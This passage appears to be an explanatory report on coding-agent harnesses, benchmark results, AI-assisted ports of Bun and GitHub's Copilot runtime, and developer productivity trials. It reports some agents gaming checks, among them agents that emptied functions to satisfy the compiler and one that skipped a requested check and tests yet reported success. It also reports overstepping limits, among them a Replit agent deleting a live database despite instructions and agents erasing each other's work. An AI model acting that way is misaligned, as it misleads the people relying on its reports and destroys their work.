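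Some harnesses have the model write a plan and then include it in every prompt. For Fan and colleagues' smallest model, this raised the pass rate on Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of runs that ended before the model edited a file fell from 69% to 28%.

The two strongest models scored slightly lower with a plan (by 2.0 and 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce), but each task cost about 30% less, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after an edit. The plan helped the weak model get started.

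The plan can also come from another model. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, changing only the source of the plan.

| Source of the plan | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The same model | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Thangarajah and colleagues credit the 15-point gain to the quality of the plan. That is true in a sense, but the planner had up to 500 turns to explore the project before writing anything, so a good plan may already identify the faulty line. The result shows that an expensive model can find the problem and a cheap one can then write the fix. The researchers did not test whether the pair beats the expensive model working alone.

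This pair is about as small as a team of agents can be. None of these component studies compares a larger team with a single agent on the same budget, so they can't show whether teamwork helps or the extra spending does. Large software projects have used many agents at once, but a project done only once has no control group.

### Memory and time

A test usually runs each agent in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own memory limit. If the agent exceeds the limit, the system may kill the container, and the task then counts as failed.

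Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts.

Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended amounts prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but most of the runs that no longer crashed got the wrong answer instead. Above three times the recommended amounts, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping agents solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of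 standard libraries, which uses up the memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and pass even under a tight limit.

Ordinary bug fixes need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about any leaderboard lead under 3 points unless the machines used are known to match.

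Time limits have mattered less in the studies that checked. In Dan and colleagues' tests of SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs hit the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those passed anyway because the code was already right, so more time could have raised the pass rate by at most 2 percentage points. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B a much longer limit on the hard tasks, no runs timed out, and it passed 32 of 89 attempts instead of 31.

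### Testing the work and trying again

Dan and colleagues found that agents that ran a test after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This held for all three models they studied, after allowing for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, or a 90% chance to about 95%.

The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, because an agent that is nearly finished runs one last test, while one that is lost may still be editing when its time runs out. Opus 5's 34 tasks without a command line also suggest that the causal effect may be small for a very strong model. Measuring that effect would require randomly blocking or forcing the final test.

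Tests have a second use, which is choosing among several attempts. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt, and a reliable test can recognize a correct fix. Three attempts fail together only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of the time:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

A user who has three candidate fixes and no test to tell them apart can only pick one at random, which succeeds 40% of the time, the same as a single attempt. With a test, the chance of ending up with a correct fix rises to 78%.

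A weak test gives part of the gain. If it accepts every correct fix but also half of the wrong ones, it accepts 70% of attempts (40% correct and 30% wrong), so only four in seven accepted fixes are correct. Three attempts then succeed about 56% of the time, and even a thousand would succeed only 57% of the time (0.4 / 0.7), because the test still accepts wrong fixes.

Real attempts are also far from independent, since a model tends to solve and fail the same tasks each time. If a model had an independent 40% chance of solving each task on every run, two runs would differ on 48% of tasks, and always picking the better result would add 24 points. Liu and Han's reruns differed on only 13% of the hard tasks, so picking the better result would add about 6.5 points. Retrying helps most when the first run failed by accident and least when the model doesn't understand the problem.

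Chance failures can be common, though. Liu and Han took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed with Qwen3.8-27B after a response was cut off or the agent stopped without changing a file, and reran them with and without an added message telling the model to continue. With the message, 63% of attempts passed, compared with 59% without it, so most of the improvement came from simply rerunning the tasks. A team that changes its harness and reruns only the failures will nearly always see an improvement, because some of those failures were due to chance.

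### More reasoning and more tokens

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and users can often set how much. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks twice with reasoning and twice without. Turning reasoning off lowered the pass rate by 11 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. For another model, HY4-Preview, turning it off in Claude Code reduced the number of tasks solved from 23 to 18 and the cost per task by a quarter. Only the drop in mini-SWE-agent is larger than chance would easily explain, and even that could be a chance result, since several comparisons were made.

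In Lewis's narrow-window test, the agent with the shortened history solved 29 more tasks than the control but used more than twice as many input tokens, 80.7 million instead of 37.8 million. The control used about 0.9 million tokens per solved task, and each additional task took about 1.5 million. The extra tokens helped because the control had been stopping too early. In METR's test of Claude Code, extra tokens made almost no difference.

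Within a fixed setup, longer runs are more likely to fail. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. This doesn't mean that a smaller budget would help, because harder tasks both take longer and fail more often. But if an agent has been working for twice as long as usual, its user has good reason to check what it is doing.

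These measurements don't show how success varies with spending in general. The models in the reasoning experiment are also small, and a stronger model could gain more from extra effort on problems hard enough to need it.

### Instruction files

Programmers often add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a project, with an overview of the code, the commands to use and the project's rules. The harness puts this file into the agent's prompt. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and companies that make agents recommend adding one.

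*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents, running four models in Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code on 300 older SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less-known projects. Files written by a model lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points on the old tasks and 2 points on the new ones, while files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the model-written files raised costs by 20% on the old tasks and 23% on the new ones, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

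The agents followed the instructions in the file. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests. The overviews did not help, since agents that had one took just as many steps to reach a file that needed changing.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect, using 17 tasks with three runs per condition. Claude Code solved 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. The study is weak evidence on its own because it is so small. By Khatri's calculation, it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

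Khatri's reading of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent should have refreshed a login token before it expired but only retried after a failure. No ordinary project file would have prevented that. But in a project whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, but a test suite's running time is the sort of information that is useful to include in a project file.

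Both studies graded the code by running tests, so following an instruction file's rules about naming or style couldn't raise the score. But some of METR's maintainers rejected patches for ignoring their project's conventions, so a short file of such rules might make code more acceptable without changing the pass rate. Nobody seems to have tested this with human reviewers.

### What the task description leaves out

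Leaving a necessary fact out of the request can hurt results far more than leaving out an instruction file. When SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, adding a missing fact to a task was often enough for all the leading systems to solve it, even though every earlier setup had failed. Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks that found 10% lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name or an exact string.

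This evidence is biased because the engineers were looking for instructions that made success nearly impossible. Adding detail to an ordinary, adequate request could have a much smaller effect. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not established how much the quality of a description matters compared with the structure of the task. A fair test would give the same agent full and vague versions of the same requests, chosen at random, and let it ask questions.

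Until then, the safest advice is to tell the agent what it couldn't discover for itself. The hotel's programmer doesn't need to say where the billing code is, because the agent will find it. But it is worth writing "This stay should come to three nights", because that specifies the correct answer and gives the agent something to test.

### Training a model for one harness

Developers can also adapt the model to the harness by training it further on successful runs. Thangarajah and colleagues took several models trained this way and tested them in four harnesses. Two of these models, both trained on runs from OpenHands, appear below with the models they started from.

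| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, after | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, but that was because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

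Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused the sensitivity, because the original models' scores vary by fewer points. I think the table supports a weaker claim. The untrained Qwen3-32B lost nearly three-quarters of its score between the same two harnesses (29.0% to 8.0%), a larger share than the Nebius model lost. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from other teams' publications, not from the same set of runs. Both trained models beat their originals in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, so training in one harness did partly carry over to the others.

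They also saw this on a small scale when they trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs that another model had produced in Claude Code. The trained model's pass rate rose by 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

The 10 points matter to safety evaluators because 576 examples are few enough for an outsider to collect. Whether this counts as elicitation is debatable, since the examples came from a different model and may have taught new skills as well as drawing out existing ones.

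### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the parts by how well the experiments support a conclusion about each, not by the size of its effect. A well-supported null result therefore ranks above a large gain that might have another cause.

| Rank | Part of the setup | What the evidence supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context management | Large gains in a narrow window, little in a wide one | No leading commercial models tested |
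| 2 | Memory limits | Up to 6 points on demanding tasks, 1 to 2 on bug fixes | One company's tests |
| 3 | Instruction files | Higher cost, no clear change in pass rate | Tests ignore style and conventions |
| 4 | Special tools | Essential for some models, useless for others | Few models, mostly single runs |
| 5 | Written plans | Help weak models, save strong ones money | Few models, mostly single runs |
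| 6 | Harness-specific training | Gains shrink in other harnesses | Starting scores from other teams |
| 7 | Complete task descriptions | Can make an impossible task easy | Tasks chosen because they were faulty |
| 8 | Reasoning effort | Effect varies with the harness | Small models, 45 tasks |
| 9 | A final test after editing | Goes with success | Correlation only |
| 10 | Larger teams of agents | Nothing yet | No comparison at equal cost |

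Retries are missing from the table because their value depends almost entirely on the test that picks the winner.

Some of these aids have already become unnecessary for the strongest models. Opus 5 doesn't need special editing tools, and strong models no longer need a written plan to fix a bug, though a plan may still save money. Project overviews are of little use to an agent that searches well. Guo and colleagues explain that companies increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, so the harness no longer has to supply them.

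The effect of context management is less permanent. Dan and colleagues gave their open-weight models windows of a million tokens, almost 50 times Lewis's narrowest, and few bug fixes fill one. But a job that runs for days can fill any window, and then it matters again how well the context is shortened. Better models also still need a machine with enough memory to run the project, and they need to be told any fact about the job that isn't written down where they can find it.

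## Reports from large software projects

Most tasks in these experiments would take one person hours or days. A few engineers have published accounts of how they used agents on projects that would take a team a year. Their setups are far more elaborate than those in the controlled studies, with dozens of agents working at once, some of them only criticizing the others' code.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

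Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and both Claude Code and OpenCode run on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release unneeded memory themselves. Bun often crashed or leaked memory because some code released memory too early, twice or never. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects code with many of these mistakes before it can run.

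Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated all of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

The starting material was unusually good. Sumner had 535,496 lines of working Zig and a large test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, one run of the suite makes about 1.39 million checks, or 2.6 per line of Zig. Sumner also ruled out design improvements during the port. Each Rust file was to look like a direct translation of its Zig file, which made the two easy to compare.

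The work went through six stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers for other agents to use.
2. They translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated all 1,448 files. None of the new code worked yet.
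4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used the list as a queue of jobs.
5. They got basic commands to start, then worked through the failing tests. On the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.
6. When the whole suite passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked by hand that no tests were being skipped, tried some commands and merged the code.

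At the peak, 64 agents worked in 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code, already accepted by the compiler, that handed a block of memory to a library to close later but then released the block immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was released, then released it a second time.

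Sumner watched the loops for most of the 11 days and usually responded to problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At first the agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when asked to make everything compile, agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

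The finished change added about 1,009,000 lines. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 35 days. Sumner read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching the differences.

### What broke in Bun, and what it cost

By July the team knew of 19 faults from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the code inside it in every build of the program, while the Rust equivalent that the agents chose runs it only in the developers' own builds. One of these assertions contained code that the program needed, so a feature that updates a web page as the programmer edits it broke for some users but kept working for the developers.

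In another case, an agent had written 64 as a placeholder where the Zig code had 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would fill in the real number. The placeholder cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. The test suite had passed with both faults in the code.

Sumner estimates the AI bill up to the merge at about $165,000, at Anthropic's customer prices. The figure excludes Sumner's own time and all work after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review by Claude. The team also set up a program that continuously feeds random input to Bun. This testing led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

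Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and it starts about 10% faster on Linux. Willison searched the files of an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number 1.4.0, when the latest public release of Bun was still 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already in wide use. Memory use in a test that bundles the same project 2,000 times fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, though some of that gain came from a separate effort to track down leaks after the port.

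On July 8, eight weeks after the merge, the public could still get the Rust version of Bun itself only as a preview. The 11 days cover passing the tests and merging the code, but the work needed for a finished release took much longer.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the harness behind its coding agent, which programmers use from the command line and in editors such as VS Code. Stephen Toub led the port of the runtime from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he writes that nobody would have had the resources for such a rewrite before agents.

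Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code that joins old parts to new ones. GitHub wrote such code because the rest of the team was still adding features. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), an interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout.

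According to Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), each agent session had its own copy of the files and its own branch, a separate line of changes merged later. A session could start others, and 15 worked in parallel on one large component. The new code was added in 128 pull requests, and the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against it throughout.

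The port took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, an average of at least 6,000 lines per pull request. The human fixes in METR's maintainer study changed about 17 lines each, so human review must have been quite different here. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no person read all of the new code.

GitHub promoted the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović, who had used a similar headline for a video, now says this is true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other products, and engineers helped with the builds. The AI bill of roughly $120,000 doesn't include the cost of their time.

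In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside the program using it. In October, users still had to turn on the faster mode. Much of the gain probably comes from Rust, so a team writing the same code by hand would have got it too.

The two ports ended with similar amounts of Rust (Bun had about 780,000 lines by July) and had similar AI bills, but GitHub's took nine times as long. This suggests that GitHub was limited by having to replace a product piece by piece while other people were changing it, rather than by how fast agents wrote code.

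### What tells the agents they are right

Both ports had an existing program that worked correctly and a large set of tests that could check for the same behavior. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains many of the most ambitious projects by noting that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, so agents can take on very large jobs if they have a reliable way to check their work.

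Checks are most reliable in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Mathematicians had proved the theorem on paper in the 1990s, so this too was partly a translation. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a person has to confirm only that the final statement matches Fermat's and that the definitions it uses are right. Nobody can state Bun's intended behavior in one line, which is why 19 faults still got past 1.39 million checks.

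The Messages API, the service through which Anthropic's customers and its own apps send requests to Claude, is a harder case. Its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and the fall of 2026, and a Rust version would need much less computing power per request than the old Python one. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. But customers had come to rely on quirks of the old service that no test covered, so passing the test suite would not have shown that the new version was safe to use. Anthropic instead used the old service as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences between the two versions.

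A project can do without a complete test suite if it has a working program to imitate. Anthropic now offers a Claude Code plugin for this kind of job. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the plugin runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. The plugin also plants errors in the code to check whether the tests detect them.

This method can only show that the new program behaves like the old one. If the hotel's programmer used agents to port the booking program to Rust and then compared the two versions on every past stay, both would bill two nights for that weekend in March, and the comparison would count this as a success.

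### Small features that went wrong

Most programming adds something new to a product, so there is no old version to copy. In January 2026, a developer with more than 15 years' experience published an account of a month of such work with Claude Code. It appeared on the website of a small company that sells practice environments to programmers. The code grew from about 100,000 lines to 150,000, and Claude wrote most of the new code. The developer had never been so productive, but several small features went badly.

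One was a page where authors could edit their profiles. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, missed about a fifth of the places that used the old profile link. It also let authors enter links that could run harmful code in a visitor's browser. The developer had asked for a check that no two authors chose the same name, but existing records with empty names conflicted with this rule. The agent left out the check, skipped its tests and reported success.

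The developer found about a dozen problems in roughly 2,000 lines, described them all in one long prompt and ran the agent again. It fixed almost none of them properly. The developer undid the whole change and gave the agent one explicit instruction at a time, which worked very well. The feature took two days, compared with an estimated week by hand.

Claude Code and Codex both failed to build another feature after hours of trying, even though it had thorough, fast tests. The company needed to store files with Google, encrypted with keys that customers could supply, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that Google didn't support this kind of encryption. The next day the developer asked for a version without encryption, which worked, and then asked for encryption to be added, which took only a few small changes. Good tests are therefore not always enough, at least for models of that generation, and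 somebody may also have to divide the job into steps that the agent can manage.

The same developer got much better results when the agent had an example to copy. Redesigning one catalog page took a full day of back-and-forth, but the agent then changed five others to match it in half an hour.

Current models would probably avoid many of the mistakes these year-old models made, but they may still pass checks by removing what is being checked. Sumner's agents used a newer model and still emptied functions to satisfy the compiler, though they also had reviewers whose instructions Sumner could tighten.

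### The last tenth of a product

The writer Drew Breunig argues that personal tools have become quick to build, but the last tenth of a finished product still takes a lot of work. The hotel's programmer can tolerate a room planner that crashes when two guests want the same room if nobody else uses it, because the programmer knows to restart it. If guests will use it, somebody has to handle that clash, take payments, protect the guests' data and answer the phone when the planner breaks.

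Siddiqi (2026) makes a similar point about companies in *The system around the code*. When an employee builds in an afternoon something the business has wanted for years, most of the work left before it can go live has little to do with writing code.

Siddiqi cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the service Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions in capital letters. Jason Lemkin, who runs a business for software founders, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. The remedy was to separate the live system from the one under development, so that an agent working on one could not reach the other. When Bun's heavier tests kept overloading the machine, Sumner likewise had the operating system limit their memory and processor use instead of relying on the prompt.

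Ports avoid much of this last tenth because the product already has a design, users and a way to reach them, so they are a poor guide to how long a new product would take. Even old products can be difficult if their requirements aren't in the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that much of the knowledge about an old system is held by other teams or found in other services. An unsupervised agent may then produce something that works but has the wrong design and fragile tests.

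### How much to conclude from a success

Sumner's agents ported code at a rate of about 1.5 million lines a month, which shows that such a pace is possible. Microsoft once advertised a job with a similar goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The essay *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines within months, but it was mainly about old systems in government and finance. Few of those are likely to have tests as thorough as Bun's, or an engineer in charge who wrote the original.

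Case reports can't give a success rate. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, Bun and GitHub. The companies chose to announce all five, and Shopify and Discord were still working on theirs. A company that gave up after a month would have little reason to publicize it, so we can't tell from the list how many others tried.

These reports also can't show which parts of an elaborate setup were necessary. Osmani's newsletter describes how 13 engineers at the software company Teleport spent three months using AI models to look for security flaws in its code. They built a system in which some agents searched each component and others challenged or judged the findings, but a plain prompt about a single file did better. Sumner's reviewers caught real bugs, but nobody has repeated the port with one reviewer per change, or with none.

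The amount of work these projects would have taken without AI is also a guess. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, and Toub thinks GitHub's would have taken a whole team a year or two. People who promote a project have a reason to guess high, but estimates for rewrites by hand are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up. An 11-day port largely avoids this delay.

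Neither company would have paid people to do this work by hand, though. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs forever, and Toub writes that agents made this category of project feasible. The $165,000 and $120,000 were therefore new spending on better versions of programs that already worked, rather than a replacement for salaries.

Nearly everyone who wrote these reports has an interest in the conclusion. Sumner works for the company that makes Claude, and GitHub rebuilt Copilot using Copilot. The skeptics have interests too. Kelley, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls "mediocre outcomes" from Sumner's early days in the Zig community, but Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned. The developer with the faulty profile page sells training to programmers and concludes that their expertise matters more than ever. The most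 credible parts of each account are those that go against its author's interest, such as Sumner's list of regressions and the developer's report of 50,000 new lines in a month.

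## Randomized trials with working developers

Sumner and Toub could only guess how long their ports would have taken without AI, because nobody also did them by hand. A randomized trial estimates the difference by randomly assigning each task to be done with AI or by hand. Over enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a difference in time is probably due to the AI.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower. The tools it tested are long out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, too many developers were unwilling to work without AI for the result to be reliable.

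### How a capable agent can cost time

An agent's user has to describe the job, wait, check the result and fix any mistakes. Together, these steps can take longer than doing the job without the agent.

Suppose the hotel's programmer has a two-hour job, and an agent gets jobs like it right 60% of the time. The programmer spends 10 minutes writing the request, 15 waiting and 25 checking the result, which makes 50 minutes. If the result is wrong, the programmer throws it away and does the job by hand. The average time with the agent is:

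50 + 0.4 × 120 = 98 minutes

That saves 22 minutes. But if the request, the wait and the check take 20 minutes together on a half-hour job, the average is 32 minutes (20 + 0.4 × 30), two minutes longer than working by hand. The agent saves time only if this overhead is less than its success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. This threshold is 72 minutes for the long job and 18 for the short one.

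Developers who know a project well are the hardest to speed up. They need less time to do the work by hand, but they spend as long as anyone else explaining the task and waiting for the agent.

Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that, for most of 2025, Claude Code needed correcting so often that it wasn't clearly faster than working without it. That changed for Willison in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which usually got everyday coding problems right the first time.

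### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Each worked on an open-source project they already contributed to, and on average they had five years' experience with it. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

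The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were fixed before the flip, producing more code or splitting one job into several couldn't make the result more favorable to AI. The developers reported their working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and most recorded their screens.

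When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result and the developers to estimate afterward how much AI had helped them. The last column gives each figure as the time needed for a task that takes an hour without AI.

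| Who estimated, and when | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, after weeks in which it had slowed them down by about that much. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take long and which would be quick (the correlations were about 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

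### Where the time went

METR's staff labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and 84 hours of video were usable for the comparison. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. The share of time with no visible activity also rose slightly. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%, so neither fully explains the slowdown.

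Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the developers expected too much of it.

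That last cause is especially important because developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to. If they could tell when it would help, having the choice should never have made them much slower. A slowdown therefore means that they often used AI when it slowed them down, or that they accepted a slower way of working because it was more pleasant. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial.

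METR also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often implement the core functionality of these same tasks correctly. It usually left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. Somebody still had to fix these problems, which can be a large part of the job in projects this strict.

### Objections to the 2025 result

The most common objection to METR's trial is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Only 44% had tried it before. METR gave live training, but it covered basics such as prompting for an edit, accepting it and undoing it. Most developers had less than 50 hours' experience, and the one who had more did well.

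There is some evidence against this objection. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But those comparisons divide an already small sample, and they can't show what happens after 500 hours. Training some developers thoroughly and others only briefly would have tested the objection directly, but METR didn't do this. Becker and colleagues note that the developers used few tokens, and that better prompting or a better harness might have produced a speedup even with the models of the time.

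The sample is also a weakness because it has only sixteen people, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their effects varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, with a 66–79% chance that the average effect is a slowdown. The range is wide mostly because of the assumption about how much trials vary, which nobody has checked for software. Still, it's a good reason not to apply the 19% to a different group of developers. Becker and colleagues give the same warning, and say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

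Other doubts have weaker support. Only 3 of 54 recordings showed a developer using AI when it was forbidden. The raw averages differ by 34%, and METR's estimate is lower because the developers' own forecasts indicated that the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The developers necessarily knew whether they could use AI, but they believed it was helping, so any unintentional bias in their timekeeping would probably have hidden a slowdown.

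### Trials that found a speedup

Most other trials have favored AI, usually on different kinds of work. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. The developers could see the tests the server had to pass. The models' training data probably included many such servers, and none of the developers had years of knowledge about the code.

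The largest trials took place inside companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave a random subset of their developers a code-completion tool rather than an agent. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased the number of tasks completed by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues object that the number of completed tasks can rise because people divide their work into smaller pieces.

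A small study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which makes the OpenHands agent, compared OpenHands with GitHub Copilot. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents solved tasks with both tools in random order. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Users who succeeded also spent roughly half as much active time with the agent as with Copilot. The time comparison covers different mixes of tasks, though, because users completed some tasks only with the agent.

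That study suggests that beginners can benefit from an agent right away, which makes lack of practice a less convincing explanation for the slowdown METR found. It also comes closest of these trials to varying the setup rather than just giving or withholding AI. None of the trials gave developers the same model in two harnesses, so they don't show whether the small differences in pass rate between Claude Code and its rivals affect how long work takes.

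Borg (2025) tested whether using AI assistants to write code affects the developers who later work on it. The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without AI assistants. In the second, new participants developed the resulting code further. Those who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from those who didn't, so any time saved in the first phase was not obviously lost in the second.

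*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had participants build websites, either leaving the coding to an agent or writing most of it themselves, then answer questions about their code and extend it. Agents raised productivity but reduced participants' understanding of the code. The reduced understanding may not matter for a website that somebody builds once, but it matters more when a programmer has to maintain the code.

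These results are hard to combine into one number, partly because researchers measure different things. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures related to productivity, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer that holds in every context.

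### The follow-up that developers wouldn't join

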